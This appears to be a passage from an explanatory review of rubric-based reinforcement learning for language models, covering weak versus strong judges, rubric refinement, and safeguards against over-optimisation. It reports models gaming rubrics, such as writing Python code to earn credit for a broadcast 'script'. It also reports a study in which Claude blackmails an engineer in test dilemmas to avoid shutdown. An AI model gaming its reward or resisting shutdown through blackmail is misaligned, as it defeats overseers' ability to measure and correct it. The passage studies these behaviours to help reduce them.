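The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom half gets less than 1%. The table applies the formula to three judges and shows the average share of the untrained model's answers that an answer from the trained model beats.

| Strength of training | Perfect judge | Judge who reverses the order of the best half | Judge who reverses the order of the worst half |
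|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 1) | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Moderate (β = 0.25) | 77% | 63% | 75% |
| Strong (β = 0.05) | 95% | 55% | 95% |

As training gets stronger, quality rises and then falls with the second judge but keeps rising with the third, even though the third makes just as many mistakes. However, the model leaves out one important kind of error. Equally good answers always get the same score in the model, whereas a judge who likes headings would give a higher score to an answer that has them.

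A rubric often can't separate the best answers because they all pass every item. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric written by GPT-4.1 and a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds criteria that distinguish them, then repeats this with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added an item requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

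They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model:

| Rubric | Health questions won | HealthBench score | Finance questions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
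| Refined with four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

Models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training. The win rates may overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The five-point gain on HealthBench is better evidence that the method works.

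The explanation for the gain is less certain. Refinement raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong answers only from 40% to 48%, counting ties as errors. Rubrics refined with four pairs of great answers from a less diverse pool reached 49% but produced a slightly worse model.

The method also needs answers better than the trained model's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily provide them for a model with 8 billion parameters, but nobody can do so for the strongest model available.

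### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the most informative test of how the judge's ability affects training. The researchers trained copies of one model using the same rubrics but different judges, either a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). In the medical runs, the judge scored about a million answers. The researchers checked the results with a panel of three leading models that were not used in training.

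| Medical questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical experts (macro-F1) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| Final HealthBench score | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The judges' agreement with experts differed by only 0.04, which would hardly matter in a single review. But after training, most of the new credits the weak judge gave were wrong. Training larger models with the weak judge produced the same rise in wrong credits, so using a more capable model did not solve the problem.

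Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. One such item in the student's rubric for the bank essay asks for a rival explanation and a historian who holds it. Splitting it in two would be safer for training.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with another model. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the model's medical answers rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not make their scores move in opposite directions.

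Limiting how much a judge reasons can have a similar effect to choosing a weaker judge. *RAR^2* (2026) reports that a judge's agreement with experts was over 15% lower with a low reasoning budget than with a high one.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A strong judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. When the panel of three models used the rubrics to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

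Part of this reversal may have occurred because the panel in the second comparison was told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate conciseness separately, which would count against long answers. But the rubrics also left a large gap, because items that reward including something carried 90% of the weight. After training, the model met more of those items and slightly fewer of the items about correctness or things to avoid.

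The total score can also hide a decline in something the rubric does cover. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the score fell steadily as the total rose. Developers should therefore track each group of criteria separately.

### Criteria compliance in the classroom

Teachers have a similar worry about students. Torrance (2008) argues in *Assessment as learning* that explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning in post-secondary education, and calls the result "criteria compliance". A student who has learned that every history essay needs a rival explanation may add one without asking whether it explains the evidence better.

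Jönsson and Prins, in *Transparency in Assessment*, cite research in which explicit criteria improved students' performance and reduced their anxiety, so the worry does not show that teachers should hide their criteria.

The most important similarity between students and models is that both are rewarded for meeting the criteria, and both may find an easier way to do so than producing good work. But a model in training gets only a score, while a student can read the criteria, ask what they are for, and care about history for reasons other than the reward.

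The comparison also suggests showing the model the criteria as an alternative to training. In the medical experiment with the weak judge, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 when its instructions included the rubric. The trained model never scored that high without the rubric. As with RefineBench's checklists, some rubric items give away part of the answer. Still, a developer who has a rubric for a particular task should try giving it to the model before training on it.

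### Training on examples or on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the difference between learning to pass a test and learning what it measures. Their test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples:

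| Training examples | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of the reasoned examples | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on advice took only about 1/28 as much text as training on the large set of dilemmas. More importantly, the model trained on advice did best in a separate automated audit of behaviour, where training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. The test alone would not have shown this difference, because the two methods did equally well on it.

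To produce the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. The written principles helped here because a capable author used them to revise its work, rather than because a judge used them to assign a score.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents described situations quite different from the test. The benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in a companion study that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on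 first.

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate text rather than to earn rubric scores, so they are only indirect evidence about rubric training. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a reward if its training encouraged that. The experiments still support keeping some tests out of training and making those tests quite different from the training examples.

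### Safeguards during training

In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over the last 200 steps. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided this drop of about 17 points, which the training judge's score did not show. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, but the researchers used it only every 20 steps.

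A developer without a stronger judge can use the "self-internalization gap" from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The model writes answers given the rubric, and a program calculates how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the gap only measures progress towards meeting the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect a bad rubric.

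**Hidden criteria.** Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no trick earned a reward every time. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so hiding criteria slowed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Hiding 60% did slightly worse than hiding none. They ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

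Because these criteria returned at later steps, the developer still needs a separate hidden set to measure quality.

*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) compared the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer from GPT-4.1, then repaired or sharpened the rubric. For example, one prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, and the model earned credit for "a script" by writing Python code. The revised rubric prohibited this and gave any answer that broke the new rule a total score of zero.

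The trained model's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 with a fixed rubric, but was still rising at step 300 with revised rubrics. The revisions depended on the reference answers. When the judge had a reference answer, people agreed with 99% of its decisions about whether the model was exploiting a criterion, compared with only 67% when it didn't. On two of three benchmarks, revising rubrics without reference answers gave worse results than leaving them unchanged. A weak overseer with no reliable reference should therefore be wary of revising a rubric during training.

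Before training, experts can compare the judge's verdicts with their own. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) made this comparison with human verdicts on 500 prompts in each of two sets. Experts should repeat the comparison on new answers, because training favors answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly. There is less direct evidence for repeated human audits, since most of these experiments used stronger models as auditors.

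A model can also help experts decide where to look. Wang and colleagues built an agent to read training logs and didn't tell it which flaw they had added. In the six runs with an exploit, the agent's best version estimated when the exploit began to within 20 steps of the reference point on average. That comparison included no clean runs, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### An invented training run

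Suppose a developer trains a model to write history essays with the student's rubric. Experts mark a sample every 100 steps, and the developer keeps a second set of criteria out of training. All these figures are invented:

| Step | Rubric score | Criteria kept out of training | Essays that experts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 41% | 40% |
| 100 | 66% | 50% | 51% |
| 200 | 78% | 55% | 57% |
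| 300 | 87% | 54% | 55% |
| 400 | 93% | 50% | 48% |
| 500 | 96% | 45% | 41% |

At first, the model learns to match figures to their sources, and all three measures rise. After step 200, it earns most of its new points by adding weak rival explanations and irrelevant facts. By step 500, the rubric score has nearly doubled, but experts pass hardly any more essays than at the start.

The developer should keep the version from step 200, but small audits might not identify it. If experts mark 50 essays at each audit, the fall from 57% to 48% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 10 points. They would need to mark about 480 essays at each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that size. To use less of the experts' time, the developer could use a stronger judge every 20 steps to check the criteria kept out of training, pause when that score stops rising,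 and ask the experts to compare only the last few versions.
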